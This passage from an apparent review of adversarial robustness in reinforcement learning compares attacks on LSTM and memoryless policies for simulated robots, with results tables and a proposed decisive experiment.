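Training against a fixed error can be misleading too. An agent that always trains with readings 0.6 too low can learn to add 0.6 to each one. If an adversary then raises the readings by 0.6, the agent's corrected values are 1.2 too high. Alternating training is meant to prevent this by changing the adversary along with the agent, but Nakanishi and colleagues point out that it takes about twice as many steps in the environment.

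### Attacks through the hidden state

An attack on a policy with memory has to take later steps into account. The adversary again faces an ordinary Markov decision process, but its state is now the pair (s_t, h_{t-1}). If the adversary shows ŝ_t, then

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, ŝ_t), and s_{t+1} has probability Σ_a π(a | h_t) p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a),

where p gives the environment's transition probabilities. The best perturbation can depend on the hidden state, and it may be one that leaves the current action unchanged and causes damage later.

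A simpler attack, which changes each observation to alter the current action as much as possible, can fail in the T-maze. In the first cell, the robot moves forward whichever signal it sees, so changing the signal would not alter the current action. At the junction, the observation no longer contains the signal. The robot may therefore appear robust, even though a small change to the observation in the first cell would send it the wrong way.

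*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the related criticism that existing attacks using a policy's gradients treat the steps of an episode as independent.

Two of the six attacks on the robots have this limitation by design. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) changes the current action as much as it can, and the snooping attack does the same to an imitation of the agent, then applies the resulting perturbation to the real one. The critic attack and robust Sarsa (RS) look for actions with a low estimated value. Their estimates include future rewards but, as originally defined, not the damage that a false observation does to the hidden state. The fifth attack is random noise. Only the sixth, a learned adversary, optimises its perturbations over the whole episode. The table compares agents trained with learned adversaries, listing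 the memoryless policy first and the LSTM second.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,153 / 3,474 | 3,384 / 3,779 | 4,541 / 5,390 | 5,388 / 5,685 |
| Critic | 3,497 / 3,524 | 3,243 / 3,915 | 4,427 / 5,196 | 5,134 / 4,008 |
| MAD | 1,679 / 3,081 | 2,596 / 3,963 | 1,891 / 3,903 | 4,623 / 4,807 |
| Snooping | 1,769 / 3,130 | 2,571 / 3,716 | 2,862 / 4,455 | 4,167 / 4,906 |
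| RS | 2,329 / 1,567 | 3,367 / 3,219 | 842 / 1,096 | 2,170 / 3,458 |
| Learned adversary | 976 / 1,224 | 2,213 / 3,463 | 33 / 716 | 2,709 / 2,485 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the LSTM's apparent advantage was about 1,200 points under MAD and snooping, but it fell by more than half, to about 560, when each agent faced the most damaging of the six attacks.

The effect is even clearer with ordinary training. On HalfCheetah, the LSTM earned 4,768 under MAD and the memoryless policy only 1,836. Under the learned adversary, the LSTM earned −886 and the memoryless policy −660. Anyone who had tested only with MAD would have concluded that memory made the agent far more robust.

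Measured robustness also depends heavily on the attack for memoryless policies. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an Ant agent with ordinary training earned 5,329 under random noise, 1,768 under MAD and −3,107 under the strongest learned attack.

The learned adversary may have been too weak against the LSTMs. Zhang and colleagues gave it an LSTM too, so it could learn to introduce an error early and exploit it later. But it had to infer the agent's hidden state from the history, which makes the search harder. An optimal attack would do at least as much damage as any other attack with the same budget, yet RS did more damage than the learned adversary to four of the 12 LSTM agents and one of the 16 memoryless agents. These counts are too small to rule out chance, but they suggest that the learned adversary fell further short of the worst case against LSTMs.

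The same question about the attack applies to the other comparisons of memory described so far:

| Comparison | Attack | Optimised through the memory? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM agents on four robots (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) | Learned adversary | Yes, by trial and error | LSTM usually better after adversarial training |
| LSTM controller on a pendulum (Barbara and colleagues, 2023) | Gradient search | Over ten samples at a time | LSTM highly sensitive |
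| Learned belief in a grid world (Sun and Zheng, 2024) | Gradient search on the current action | No | Belief better than a standard agent |
| Seven memory architectures (Wang and colleagues, 2026) | None, only noise or shuffling | No | Lower returns without noise, lasting effects with it |

Of the two results in favour of memory, the robot result is stronger evidence because the adversary optimised the return of the whole episode. The grid-world result could reflect a weak attack, because none of the attacks targeted the belief. Both results give only an upper limit on the worst-case return.

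### A comparison that would decide

The evidence that memory helps and the evidence that it harms mostly concern different conditions. Memory can help when perturbations make states that need different actions look alike and the history still contains reliable information, such as the agent's own actions or readings whose errors vary, provided the agent learns to use that information under attack. Memory is likely to harm when the current observation is enough, when training includes no adversary, or when consistent errors exceed the signal. When the current observation is enough, a designer who needs a certificate has a further reason to avoid memory, because a sequence certificate has to cover many more perturbations for no benefit.

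The dispute is over tasks like the four robots, where the agent observes the full state but an adversary can perturb that observation. A fair test would be to train two versions of the same recurrent network, one of which resets its hidden state at every step. Both would have the same number of weights, so a difference between them would be due to memory. Each version would be trained against learned adversaries, with and without the smoothness penalty. This would include the missing case of a memoryless agent trained with both the adversaries and the penalty.

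The attacks would have to include an adversary that receives the true state and the agent's hidden state, and a gradient search through the whole episode. The hidden state adds nothing to an attack on the version that resets, so the extra information would strengthen only the attack on the version with memory. If the version with memory still earned more reward across all training runs, not only in the median one, memory would be the likely cause. If its advantage disappeared, the 2021 results would mainly reflect how hard it is to attack an LSTM without knowing its hidden state.
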